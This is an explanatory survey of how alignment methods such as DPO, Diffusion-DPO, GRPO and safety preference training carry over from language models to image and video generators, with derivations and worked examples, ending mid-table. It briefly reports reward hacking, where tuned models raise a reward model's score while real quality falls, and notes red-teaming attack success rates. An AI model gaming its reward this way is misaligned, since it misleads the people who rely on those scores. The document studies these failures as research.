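# Which alignment techniques transfer between language models and image generators

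## How text, image and video generators work, and what it means for a technique to transfer

Generative AI models produce text, pictures or video in response to a prompt. They learn by imitating a large collection of existing material, which usually includes things their developers do not want them to reproduce. Researchers use "alignment" to mean the further work of making a model's outputs closer to what people want and less likely to do harm. Developers tune both language models and image and video generators on human preferences, remove particular concepts from them, attack them to find weaknesses (red-teaming) and mark their outputs so that others can recognise them later (watermarking).

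Most of the methods started with language models. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, searched Google Scholar by keyword on 1 September 2024 and found 1,070 alignment papers on large language models and 85 on diffusion models, the family behind most image generators of the time. The size of the two fields explains only part of the gap. The same search found 21,500 papers on language models and 6,460 on diffusion models, so roughly one language-model paper in 20 dealt with alignment, compared with one diffusion paper in 76. These counts are crude because "alignment" has other meanings, and the search would have missed a paper on deleting nudity from an image generator if it used neither that word nor "preference optimization". Still, anyone who wanted to align an image generator in 2024 had many more methods to borrow from text than methods developed for images.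 Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, also trace the image work back to the success of human-feedback training in language models. Concept erasure is an exception, since it went from image generators to language models.

How well a borrowed method works depends a good deal on how the two kinds of model generate, so the mechanics come first.

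### Text, one token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The sampler picks one, appends it and runs the network again. Researchers call a model that generates this way autoregressive. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole text $x$ in answer to a prompt $c$:

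$$p_\theta(x\mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i},c)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $x_{<i}$ for the tokens before the $i$-th. If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the answer has probability 0.36. At each step, the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so the product needs no correction and training can maximise the exact likelihood of the data, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains. Generation is slow, however, because the model can't produce a token until it has produced the one before it.

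Many alignment methods for language models depend on the exact probability a model assigns to an answer. Direct preference methods, for instance, compare an answer's probability under the tuned model with its probability under the original. With a language model, this comparison takes a single pass through each network.

### Images, by removing noise

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps. To train one, engineers take a clean image $x_0$, draw random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size and mix the two:

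$$x_t=\alpha_t x_0+\sigma_t\epsilon$$

The time $t$ sets the noise level, from a clean picture at $t=0$ to almost pure noise at the end. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the mixture, the noise level and the prompt, and training minimises the squared error of its guess at the noise:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon\rVert^2$$

To generate a picture, the sampler starts with pure noise, subtracts part of the noise that the network predicts, usually adds back a little fresh noise, and repeats. A single step would produce a blur, because many clean pictures are compatible with a very noisy one, and the guess with the smallest squared error is their average. Early steps settle the overall layout and later ones fill in detail. The original procedure typically takes 1,000 steps, but better numerical solvers need far fewer.

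Newer image models such as SD3.5 and FLUX use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, according to the watermarking paper *CLaW* (2026). Flow matching mixes image and noise along a straight line, $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$, and the network learns the velocity along that line, $\epsilon-x_0$. The sampler then follows this velocity backwards from noise to image. Lai and colleagues treat flow matching as essentially equivalent to ordinary diffusion, and *Introduction to Stochastic Differential Equations for Generative Machine Learning* (Winther, Jeha and colleagues, 2026) derives both from one general approach. One difference that matters for some alignment methods is that following the velocity adds no randomness once the starting noise is fixed.

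Now suppose someone wants the probability of a finished image. Many different sequences of half-denoised pictures can end in the same $x_0$, and its probability adds up all of them:

$$p_\theta(x_0\mid c)=\int p_\theta(x_0,x_1,\dots,x_T\mid c)\,dx_1\cdots dx_T$$

This integral can't be computed exactly because every step in the sequence passes through a neural network. The usual alternative is to train on the evidence lower bound, which never exceeds the true log-probability and which *Generative Models* (2026) derives in full. The squared-error loss above, used in everyday training, differs from this bound because it drops the weights that the bound gives to different noise levels.

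There is another route. If the sampler moves deterministically along a velocity field $v$, one can run a given image forwards into noise and keep track of how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around it:

$$\log p_\theta(x_0)=\log p_{\text{prior}}(x_T)+\int_0^T \nabla\cdot v(x_t,t)\,dt$$

In principle this is exact, but the divergence $\nabla\cdot v$ is slow to compute because it has a term for every number in the image. Even a 32-by-32-pixel colour thumbnail has 3,072 terms, and summing them exactly takes about that many backward passes through the network at every step. Researchers therefore estimate the sum with a few random vectors. Even with the exact sum, the result would typically be approximate, as *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) points out, because both the network and the numerical solution are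 approximate.

*Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) also found that the estimates were high for plain images and low for busy ones, when computed with two random vectors on CIFAR-10, a standard set of such thumbnails. The score is therefore a poor guide to whether people would like an image. This bias may do less harm in preference tuning, which compares the same image under two models, because a bias common to both should partly cancel, though the estimates would still be noisy and take a lot of compute.

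### Guidance

A diffusion model trained on captioned images often follows the caption only loosely. Nearly every image generator corrects this with classifier-free guidance. During training, engineers replace the prompt with an empty one in a fraction of examples, typically a tenth, so that the same network learns to denoise both with and without a prompt. During generation, the sampler makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

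$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)+\omega\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

With $\omega=0$ the prompt has no effect, and with $\omega=1$ the sampler uses the ordinary prompted prediction. Raising $\omega$ above 1 makes pictures follow the prompt more closely and vary less. The technique also works with flow matching and on video. *CFG-Zero* (2025) tests an improved version on the image models SD3.5 and Flux and the video model Wan-2.1.

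Guidance further complicates the question of probability. *CACFG* (2026) observes that guided sampling no longer follows a true diffusion process, even though it produces better-looking pictures. A chatbot's sampling settings also alter its distribution (a "temperature" setting can make likely tokens likelier), but one can still compute the altered probabilities token by token. For an image generator, even a perfect value for $p_\theta(x_0\mid c)$ would describe the unguided model, which hardly anyone uses. Guidance also alters the effect of editing the weights, because the edit changes two predictions and the sampler amplifies the gap between them. The picture can therefore change more or less than the edit alone would suggest.

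### The product around the network

The denoising network is only one part of an image generator. *Semantic Guidance Tuning for Text-To-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) describes the parts of Stable Diffusion, the best-known open model. Its text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors, is the text half of CLIP, a model that learned to match captions with images. The denoising network uses those vectors at every step. It works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and a decoder expands the finished latent into pixels.

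So the image generator contains a kind of language model, but that model only processes the input text. No part of this chain can reply with a refusal, so any refusal has to come from a component outside it.

Commercial products add such components. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, a system card (a developer's published account of a product's tests and safeguards), describes a chat model that can decline a request before image generation starts. A monitor then checks all text and images going into the image tool, and checks the finished picture before the user sees it. A user whose request is blocked cannot easily tell which component blocked it. In red-teaming, an attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that end in a harmful output) therefore measures the whole system when testers attack a product, but only the network when they attack downloaded weights.

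Video generators extend the same methods to many frames. *Seer* (2023) notes that video diffusion therefore takes far more computation than image diffusion, which is a problem for any alignment method that needs many samples per prompt. The filters also have more to check in video. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2*, the system card for its video generator, safety models examine the prompt, frames of the output, transcripts of the audio and written descriptions of the scene. A filter that checks frames one at a time can still miss harm that comes from the movement between them.

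### One model for text and images

Some newer systems drop the division between a chat model and a separate image model. A unified multimodal model produces both text and images, with some or all of its weights shared between them. (A modality is a kind of content: text, still images or video.) Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, study the strictest version, in which a tokeniser cuts images into discrete visual tokens and one autoregressive network predicts them exactly as it predicts words:

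$$p_\theta(x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Each $x_t$ can be a piece of text or a piece of an image, and $t$ now counts tokens. Such a model assigns an exact probability to its image tokens, just as it does to its words. Some people use the term more loosely, and Zeng and colleagues point out that it can cover models whose text and image parts have mostly separate weights.

Commercial developers have moved the same way. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as embedded "deep in the architecture" of GPT‑4o, in contrast with the earlier DALL·E 3 series. One of OpenAI's published demonstration prompts for the new generator asks for a photograph of a whiteboard listing the pros and cons of modelling text, pixels and sound with one large autoregressive transformer. One of the pros is a "unified post-training stack". A demonstration prompt is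 weak evidence of how OpenAI trains its models, but the phrase does capture why a shared model is attractive for alignment, since tuning it once might improve both its text and its images.

### Four questions inside "does it transfer?"

Whether they would both improve is an empirical matter, and "transfer" is a slippery word for it. People use it for at least four things:

1. **Does the recipe work?** Researchers take a training or marking method from one kind of generator and derive it again for another. No weights or vectors move across. Lamba and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation does transfer in this sense, provided that each family of generators gets estimators suited to its own likelihood or way of sampling.
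2. **Does a learned intervention carry over?** Here researchers make one specific change and look for its effect elsewhere. They might compute from text alone a direction in a model's internal activations that makes its writing happier, add that direction while the model draws, and see whether the people in the picture smile.
3. **Does training in one modality change behaviour in another?** A developer trains a unified model to refuse harmful requests for text, and nobody touches its image training. Does it now refuse to draw the same things?
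4. **Does the same failure recur?** Language models tuned against a reward model, a network that predicts human ratings, can push the score up while the real quality falls. Image generators do this too, as Lamba and colleagues report.

Transfer in one of these senses is only weak evidence of transfer in the others. Preference tuning works on both language models and image generators, but a chatbot's tuned weights can't be used in Stable Diffusion's denoiser, where the layers have different shapes and do a different job. For a learned intervention to transfer, the two models need something in common, such as shared weights or, if a much-discussed hypothesis is right, similar representations that they learned separately. The same failure can occur in both kinds of model without either of these. Reward hacking, for example, may require only an imperfect reward model and enough pressure to score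 well on it.

Nearly all the evidence is also confounded, because a typical chatbot and a typical image generator differ in at least three ways. They differ in what they produce (text or pictures) and in how they produce it (autoregressively or by removing noise). The image product also usually has a text encoder and a decoder that the chatbot lacks, with different filters around them. If an attack fails on the chatbot and succeeds on the image generator, the cause could be that harm is harder to define in pictures, that the text encoder never learned to refuse, or that the output filter is weak. Zeng and colleagues similarly point out that mainstream systems cannot be used to test whether a direction found in one modality steers the other, because these systems use separate networks for text-to-image and image-to-text.

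Less typical models help separate these causes. Diffusion language models and autoregressive image generators break the usual link between modality and architecture, and a unified model lets researchers compare two modalities within one set of weights. The choice of image tokens can still confound that comparison. Of the three unified models that Zeng and colleagues tested, UniAR builds its image tokens from a vision encoder already aligned with language, while Emu3.5 and Liquid use tokens trained to reconstruct pixels. A technique that transfers from text to images in UniAR may do so partly because of that encoder.

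## Learning from preference pairs: direct preference optimization moved to diffusion models

Most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one, and the same is true of pictures. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made such comparisons a standard way to align language models. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three phases. First, engineers fine-tune a model on example answers. Second, they sample two answers to each prompt, ask people to pick the better one, and train a reward model to predict the choice. Third, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise the predicted reward of its answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model. This last phase takes a lot of computation and is often unstable, partly because the model has to keep generating new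 answers during training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) replaces both the reward model and the reinforcement learning with a single loss on the preference pairs.

### The reward implied by a ratio of probabilities

The last phase of RLHF maximises the expected reward $r$ minus the penalty:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\,[r(c,x)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\big)$$

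Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new model has moved away from it. A larger $\beta$ makes movement more costly. The exact solution is

$$p^*(x\mid c)=\frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{r(c,x)/\beta}$$

so the best model keeps the original probabilities but scales up the answers with high rewards. The divisor $Z(c)$ makes the results add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. Solving for the reward gives

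$$r(c,x)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)}+\beta\log Z(c)$$

Apart from the last term, then, an answer's reward is just how much more likely the answer has become, on a log scale. The last term drops out as well. In the usual model of human choice, named after Bradley and Terry, the probability that someone picks answer $x^+$ over $x^-$ depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers share a prompt, so $\log Z(c)$ cancels. This leaves a margin

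$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x^+\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^+\mid c)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(x^-\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^-\mid c)}\right]$$

and a loss of $\log(1+e^{-m})$, averaged over the pairs.

Suppose tuning raises the log-probability of the chosen answer from −40 to −35 and lowers that of the rejected one from −42 to −57. With $\beta=0.1$ the margin is $0.1\times(5+15)=2$. The loss is 0.127, down from 0.693 when the two models were identical.

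Pairs that already have a wide margin contribute little to the next update. Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising the log-probability of chosen answers and lowering that of rejected ones without this weighting, and the resulting summaries degenerated into the word "when" repeated for several lines. DPO did at least as well as RLHF on summarisation and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to six billion parameters.

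### What breaks in a diffusion model, and the repair

Calculating the margin requires the probability of the finished output, which is impractical to compute exactly for a diffusion model. Diffusion-DPO, which Bram Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, works around this problem in several steps that the survey by Liu and colleagues describes in full.

It begins by comparing whole denoising paths instead of finished pictures. Each step on a path has a probability that is easy to compute, because the sampler draws $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around the network's prediction. The log-ratio for a path is therefore a sum over its $T$ steps:

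$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0:T}\mid c)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}$$

An image's implied reward is $\beta$ times the average of this sum over the paths that end in it.

Training on that directly would mean running and storing every step for every pair. A sum over $T$ steps equals $T$ times the average step, so picking one step at random and multiplying by $T$ would take much less computation. But the average sits inside the function $\log(1+e^{-m})$. Because this function curves upwards, the average of the losses is at least as large as the loss at the average margin (Jensen's inequality). Diffusion-DPO minimises the average of the losses, which is an upper bound on the intended loss. The bound can be loose. With only two steps, with margins of 0 and 4, the loss at the average margin would be 0.127, while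 the average of the losses would be 0.356.

Sampling the path of half-denoised pictures through which the model would have reached a given image is intractable. Diffusion-DPO instead adds noise to the finished image up to level $t$ and treats the result as a point on that path. This is an approximation, not a bound, so a lower final loss doesn't strictly guarantee anything about the probabilities in the original DPO margin.

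What remains is a comparison of Gaussians, and the log-probability of a Gaussian is minus a squared distance, up to constants. Write the denoising error of a network on a noisy image as

$$e_\theta(x)=\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon\rVert^2$$

The margin then becomes

$$m=-B\Big[\big(e_\theta(x^+)-e_{\text{ref}}(x^+)\big)-\big(e_\theta(x^-)-e_{\text{ref}}(x^-)\big)\Big]$$

and the loss is again $\log(1+e^{-m})$. The factor $B$ combines $\beta$, the number of steps $T$ and a weight for the noise level, which *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) writes out separately. In effect, the network learns to denoise preferred images better than the frozen copy does, and rejected images worse.

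Each update needs only four prediction errors, one from each of two networks on each of two noisy images. Implementations differ slightly in how they add the noise. The pseudocode in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025), a later variant, picks one of 1,000 noise levels and adds the same noise to both images, whereas *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) draws separate noise for each. Flow-matching models use the error in the predicted velocity instead of the error in the predicted noise.

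### Why the strength is in the thousands

Rafailov and colleagues set $\beta$, which controls how tightly the model is tied to its starting point, to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for one summarisation task. Diffusion-DPO typically uses a value between 2,000 and 5,000. Because $\beta$ multiplies quantities on very different scales in the two methods, the larger values don't mean that the image model is tied to its starting point tens of thousands of times more tightly.

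Part of the gap is the factor $T$, often 1,000, which many implementations fold into $\beta$. Most of the rest comes from a difference in units. A text answer's log-probability is a sum over tokens, and in the example above the two answers moved apart by 20. Programs often average the denoising error over all the numbers in the latent, and this average may change by only a thousandth during tuning. A factor in the thousands makes the margin large enough for the loss to respond to it. A latent in Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD 1.5) has 16,384 numbers, so a factor of 2,000 on the averaged error is the same as about 0.12 on the summed error. This is so close to 0.1 partly by luck, because other factors also go into $B$.

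It also means values of $\beta$ from different papers may not be comparable. For instance, *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts a factor of one half in front of each squared error, which halves the margin for the same $\beta$.

### The same loss for a better and a worse model

Take $B=2{,}000$ and errors averaged over the latent. The frozen copy has an error of 0.100 on the preferred image and 0.120 on the rejected one. Here are two ways tuning could go:

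| | Error on preferred image | Error on rejected image | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.100 | 0.120 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Preferred image improves | 0.099 | 0.1205 | 3 | 0.049 |
| Both images get worse | 0.102 | 0.1235 | 3 | 0.049 |

In the last row, the network models the preferred image worse than it did before training, but the loss is the same because the loss depends only on the gap between the two changes.

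Fu and colleagues observed this when they tuned SD 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO. The margin widened as intended, but both errors tended to rise. In longer runs, automated quality scores improved early and then levelled off or fell, and the pictures developed oversaturated colours and texture artefacts.

The cause lies in the gradients, the directions in which a change of weights alters each error. Call them $g^+$ for the preferred image and $g^-$ for the rejected one. A small update that lowers one error and raises the other changes the preferred image's error in proportion to

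$$-\big(\lVert g^+\rVert^2-g^+\!\cdot g^-\big)$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the part of the update that raises the rejected image's error also raises the preferred image's error. For example, if $g^+$ has length 1, $g^-$ has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, the bracket is $1-1.6=-0.6$, and the full update raises the preferred image's error.

Text DPO has the same defect, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The preferred answer becomes less likely even as the gap between the two answers grows. Using a single prompt and one-word answers, they trained a small language model, OLMo-1B, to favour "No" over "Never". The average probability of "No" over ten runs fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct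 to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. They trace the effect to pairs whose two answers have similar internal representations, which fits the geometry above. Removing the most similar pairs worked better than adding an ordinary fine-tuning term to the loss. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that both answers also became less likely in another small model, Pythia-410M.

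The defect therefore comes from the loss, not from the image format or the denoising process, but its effects differ between the two kinds of model. Probabilities over text must sum to one, so when "No" loses probability, it is possible to check which words gained it. A gain for the opposite answer is plainly dangerous. In a diffusion model, the visible effect is usually a general decline in quality.

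### Human judgements of the first version

Two of Diffusion-DPO's ten authors, Rafael Rafailov and Stefano Ermon, had also worked on the original DPO paper. Salesforce's *Aligning Diffusion Models to Human Preferences*, the team's own account, describes how they tuned SDXL, a larger successor to SD 1.5, on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of human choices between two generated images for the same caption. They then generated images for two sets of test prompts, one of 1,632 and one of 800, and asked five people to judge each comparison. The majority preferred the tuned model to the original about two-thirds of the time.

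The team also compared it with commercial models. The original SDXL won 42% of comparisons against Midjourney 5.1, and the tuned version won 51%. With 346 comparisons, the standard error is nearly three percentage points, so the 51% result is effectively a tie. Against Meta's Emu, the win rate rose from 39% to 46% on 200 captions. These commercial models are long out of date, but the results showed that the method could work on a diffusion model, and developers adopted it. According to Liu and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 3 used Diffusion-DPO on its large base models.

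### Successors: better losses and cheaper pairs

Later work has mostly tried to fix the loss or avoid the cost of human labels. Nearly all the win rates below come from automated judges (networks that score images) rather than people. A win rate here is the share of prompts on which the judge scores the tuned model's picture above the original model's. One judge, PickScore, was trained on Pick-a-Pic, the same data used to train many of the methods.

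Zhu, Xiao and Honavar (2025), in *DSPO*, argue that Diffusion-DPO stays too close to its origins in language models. In their conference slides, they name the upper bound as a possible limit on performance. In pretraining, a denoiser learns to predict noise, and this prediction is, up to scale, an estimate of the "score", the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. DSPO trains the network to match the score of the images that people prefer, so that tuning has the same kind of objective as pretraining.

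Fu and colleagues keep the original loss but weaken the push against the rejected image when it would harm the preferred one. To first order, the preferred image's error does not rise if the weight $\lambda$ on the rejected side satisfies

$$\lambda\le\frac{\lVert g^+\rVert^2}{g^+\!\cdot g^-}$$

which comes to 0.625 in the numerical example above. Computing this from gradients for all the weights is slow, so they use gradients at the network's output and tighten the limit to allow for the error. On SD 1.5 they tighten it by 90%, which would leave a weight of about 0.06 in the example. The average win rate over the original SD 1.5, across five judges, rose from 66.75% with plain Diffusion-DPO to 77.3%.

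At such a low weight, the rejected image hardly counts. One may wonder whether it is worth having at all, and the comparison that Xian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs*, compiled for SD 1.5 makes the doubt sharper. These are win rates on Pick-a-Pic prompts, in per cent, with all but the text-pair figures taken from the DSPO paper:

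| Method | Training examples | PickScore | HPS | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Captioned images, no rejected ones | 70.2 | 84.2 | 76.4 |
| Diffusion-DPO | Preferred and rejected images | 71.6 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| Text pairs | One image, two captions | 70.6 | 75.8 | 75.8 |
| DSPO | Preferred and rejected images | 73.6 | 84.8 | 78.0 |

Ordinary fine-tuning beats Diffusion-DPO according to two of the three judges and is only slightly behind DSPO. On the stronger SDXL, however, Fu and colleagues found that fine-tuning lowered the average ImageReward score from 0.905 to 0.853, while Diffusion-DPO raised it to 1.016 and the safeguarded version to 1.033. A likely explanation is that the preferred images in Pick-a-Pic are better than SD 1.5's output but no better than SDXL's, so imitating them doesn't help SDXL, but it can still learn from the comparison between two images.

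The method in the third row of the table uses no human comparisons. Xian and colleagues point out that image preferences are expensive to collect, may become outdated when the base model changes, and conflate beauty, technical quality and faithfulness to the prompt. Their method takes a captioned image and has a language model write a wrong caption, for instance by changing "inside" to "outside". The two captions form the preference pair. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a caption given an image involves both $p_\theta(x\mid c)$ and the overall probability of the image, $p_\theta(x)$. Since the image is the same for both captions, $p_\theta(x)$ cancels, leaving the usual DPO loss with two prompts in place of two images.

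Their first attempts degraded the images after several training steps, and they had to cap the term for the wrong caption. This looks like the same weakness, because without a cap the network can keep widening the margin by getting worse on the rejected side. With the cap, the method beats Diffusion-DPO on two of the three judges in the table. It trails DSPO on all three, so human comparisons still seem to help when the loss uses them well.

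### Harmful content

Safety training has to be stricter about rejected images than preference tuning for beauty, because the rejected image may be what the developer wants to prevent. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO style Diffusion Aligning Frameworks*, warn that existing methods may make rejected samples more likely. The loss allows this, because if the errors in the worked example fell to 0.097 and 0.1185, the network would model both images better, but the loss would still be 0.049.

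*AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), also called SafetyDPO, uses Diffusion-DPO to reduce harmful images. The method starts from 723 harmful concepts in seven categories, such as violence and self-harm. A language model writes an unsafe prompt for each concept, then rewrites it to remove the harmful part while changing little else. The image generator generates an image from each prompt. Training then makes the safe image the preferred output for the unsafe prompt. A second loss term does the same for the safe prompt, so that the generator can still follow harmless instructions. The method trains a small add-on to the weights for each category and merges the seven into one.

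Training cut the share of SD 1.5's images that classifiers flagged as inappropriate from 51% to 7% on the method's own test prompts, and from 36% to 11% and 52% to 16% on two sets of human-written prompts. Image quality on harmless captions barely changed for SD 1.5, but SDXL's FID, a standard measure of distance from real photographs (lower is better), rose from 68.9 to 75.2. The best competing method, which erases concepts, had a rate of 22% on the first test. However, it was given only the seven category names, because the competing methods collapsed when given the full list of concepts.

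A language model's preferred response to a harmful request is usually a refusal, so one experiment tested two visual equivalents as the preferred image. Training on a plain black image left 21% of outputs inappropriate, and training on a warning sign over the unsafe picture left 16%, against 7% for the matching safe scene. The training method transferred to images, but refusal worked less well as a target than a safe scene did. The size of that gap is uncertain. In another test, training on a tenth of the data left 10% of outputs inappropriate and training on half left 17%. More data would normally be expected to help, so this suggests that results vary a good deal between runs.

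AlignGuard's safe and unsafe images are also deliberately similar, so that training focuses on the harmful details. Razin and colleagues' reasoning implies that similar pairs are the risky ones in text. AlignGuard's low rates of unsafe output suggest that any damage from this similarity was tolerable here.

### Video

A video generator can use the same loss, with a clip in place of the image. *TeleBoost* (2026) applies it after ordinary fine-tuning to suppress faults such as frozen frames, warped shapes and lifeless "zombie" motion. Fine-tuning on good clips can't penalise these faults directly because it includes no bad ones.

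Labeling is a bigger problem for video than for still images. A pair of five-second clips at 24 frames per second contains 240 frames, and a single label has to cover all of them, even if one clip starts well and gets much worse by the end. *DenseDPO* (2025) therefore collects preferences for segments along the length of the video. With one label per second, the same pair would yield five labels. *DenseDPO* also builds pairs of clips with a similar structure, so that each moment in one can be compared with the same moment in the other.

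*Temporal Concentration from Rollout Errors* (2026) analyses Flow-DPO, the version for flow-matching models, and finds that this similarity between the two clips can lead training to make the preferred one less likely. The clips' gradients line up, and if the rejected clip's gradient is larger, the update lowers the preferred clip's likelihood. The paper adds a penalty to counter this, while *Reg-DPO* (2025) adds an ordinary fine-tuning term. This makes it hard for developers of video models to choose data, because the pairs that are easiest to compare moment by moment are also the most likely to cause the problem.

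## Reinforcement learning with group-relative rewards: GRPO moved to image and video generators

DPO usually learns from pairs that people compared before training began, so it doesn't see the mistakes a model starts making as it changes. Reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring the model's own new outputs throughout training, and the score can come from almost anything, such as an object detector that counts the giraffes in a picture. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) reduced the computation enough for the approach to be widely used on language models, and in May 2025 two teams published versions for image and video generators. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 papers since then.

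### GRPO on a language model

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to train a language model on mathematics problems. The usual method at the time, proximal policy optimization (PPO), compares each answer's reward with a prediction from a second network, which is typically about as large as the language model. GRPO drops this network. It samples a group of answers to the same question (64 in DeepSeekMath) and compares their rewards with each other. This saves memory but usually takes many more samples per prompt (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

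The comparison produces an "advantage" for each answer, which is its reward $r_i$ minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If four answers have rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.224, so the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 give the same advantages. GRPO can therefore use a reward on any scale, but when all the answers are about equally good, it treats trivial differences between them as large ones.

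Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. Training then compares the token's probability under the updated model with its probability under the model that generated the answer. Calling this ratio $\rho$, the objective for each token is

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

With $\varepsilon=0.2$, making the best answer's tokens more likely raises the objective only until the ratio reaches 1.2. Making the worst answer's tokens less likely raises it only until the ratio falls to 0.8. Clipping thus limits how far one batch of answers can move the model, while the last term penalises the total drift from the original model.

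### Denoising steps as actions

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted GRPO to flow-matching image generators by treating each denoising step like a token. At each step, the model starts from a noisy image and samples a slightly cleaner one. The reward comes after the last step. Sampling a group of images, scoring them and normalising the rewards work exactly as they do for text.

GRPO's probability ratio is difficult to apply to flow-matching models because their samplers normally follow the learned velocity $v_\theta$ deterministically, as described by an ordinary differential equation (ODE). Each noisy image has only one possible successor, so training has no choices to make more or less likely. This is a problem even though different starting noise produces different pictures, and a group can therefore contain both good and bad ones.

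Flow-GRPO therefore replaces the ODE with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which adds randomness at every step. For a step of size $h$, the new rule is

$$x_{t-h}=x_t-h\,v_\theta-h\,\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat\epsilon+\sigma_t\sqrt{h}\,z,\qquad \hat\epsilon=x_t+(1-t)\,v_\theta$$

where $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its strength. The first two terms are the ordinary deterministic step. The quantity $\hat\epsilon$ is the network's estimate of the noise already in the image, so the third term removes a little extra noise to make room for the new noise in the fourth.

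These two changes balance exactly when the steps are very small. Random noise spreads out the distribution $p_t$ of noisy images, changing it at a rate of $\tfrac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla^2p_t$. A drift of $\tfrac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla\log p_t$ towards more probable images changes it by

$$-\nabla\!\cdot\!\Big(p_t\,\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla\log p_t\Big)=-\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla^2p_t$$

which cancels the spreading. In flow matching, $\nabla\log p_t$ equals $-\hat\epsilon/t$, and substituting this gives the third term of the rule. The random sampler therefore generates the same distribution of images as the deterministic one, apart from errors due to finite steps and an imperfect network. With 40 steps, Liu, Liu and colleagues could see no difference in the results.

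Each step is now a draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_\theta$ and standard deviation $s_t=\sigma_t\sqrt h$. The ratio $\rho$ is easy to compute from this, and so is the drift penalty:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{\lVert\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}{2s_t^2}$$

Flow-GRPO sets the noise level to $\sigma_t=a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, with $a=0.7$. At $a=0.1$, the model explored too little and improved slowly. Far too much noise ruined the images, so every reward was zero and training failed. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) keeps the deterministic sampler instead of converting it to an SDE.

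Generating whole groups of images takes a lot of compute, so Flow-GRPO uses only 10 denoising steps during training and returns to 40 afterwards. The training images have blurred details and shifted colours, but this is acceptable because GRPO only compares the images within a group. Training ran more than four times faster and reached the same reward.

### Gains in composition and text rendering

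The main experiments tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 24 A800 GPUs, with 24 images in each group. One used GenEval, a benchmark in which an object detector checks whether a picture has the right objects, in the right numbers, colours and positions. Another rewarded the model for writing a requested phrase on a sign.

| Test | Original model | After Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 0.63 | 0.95 |
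| GenEval, counting | 0.50 | 0.95 |
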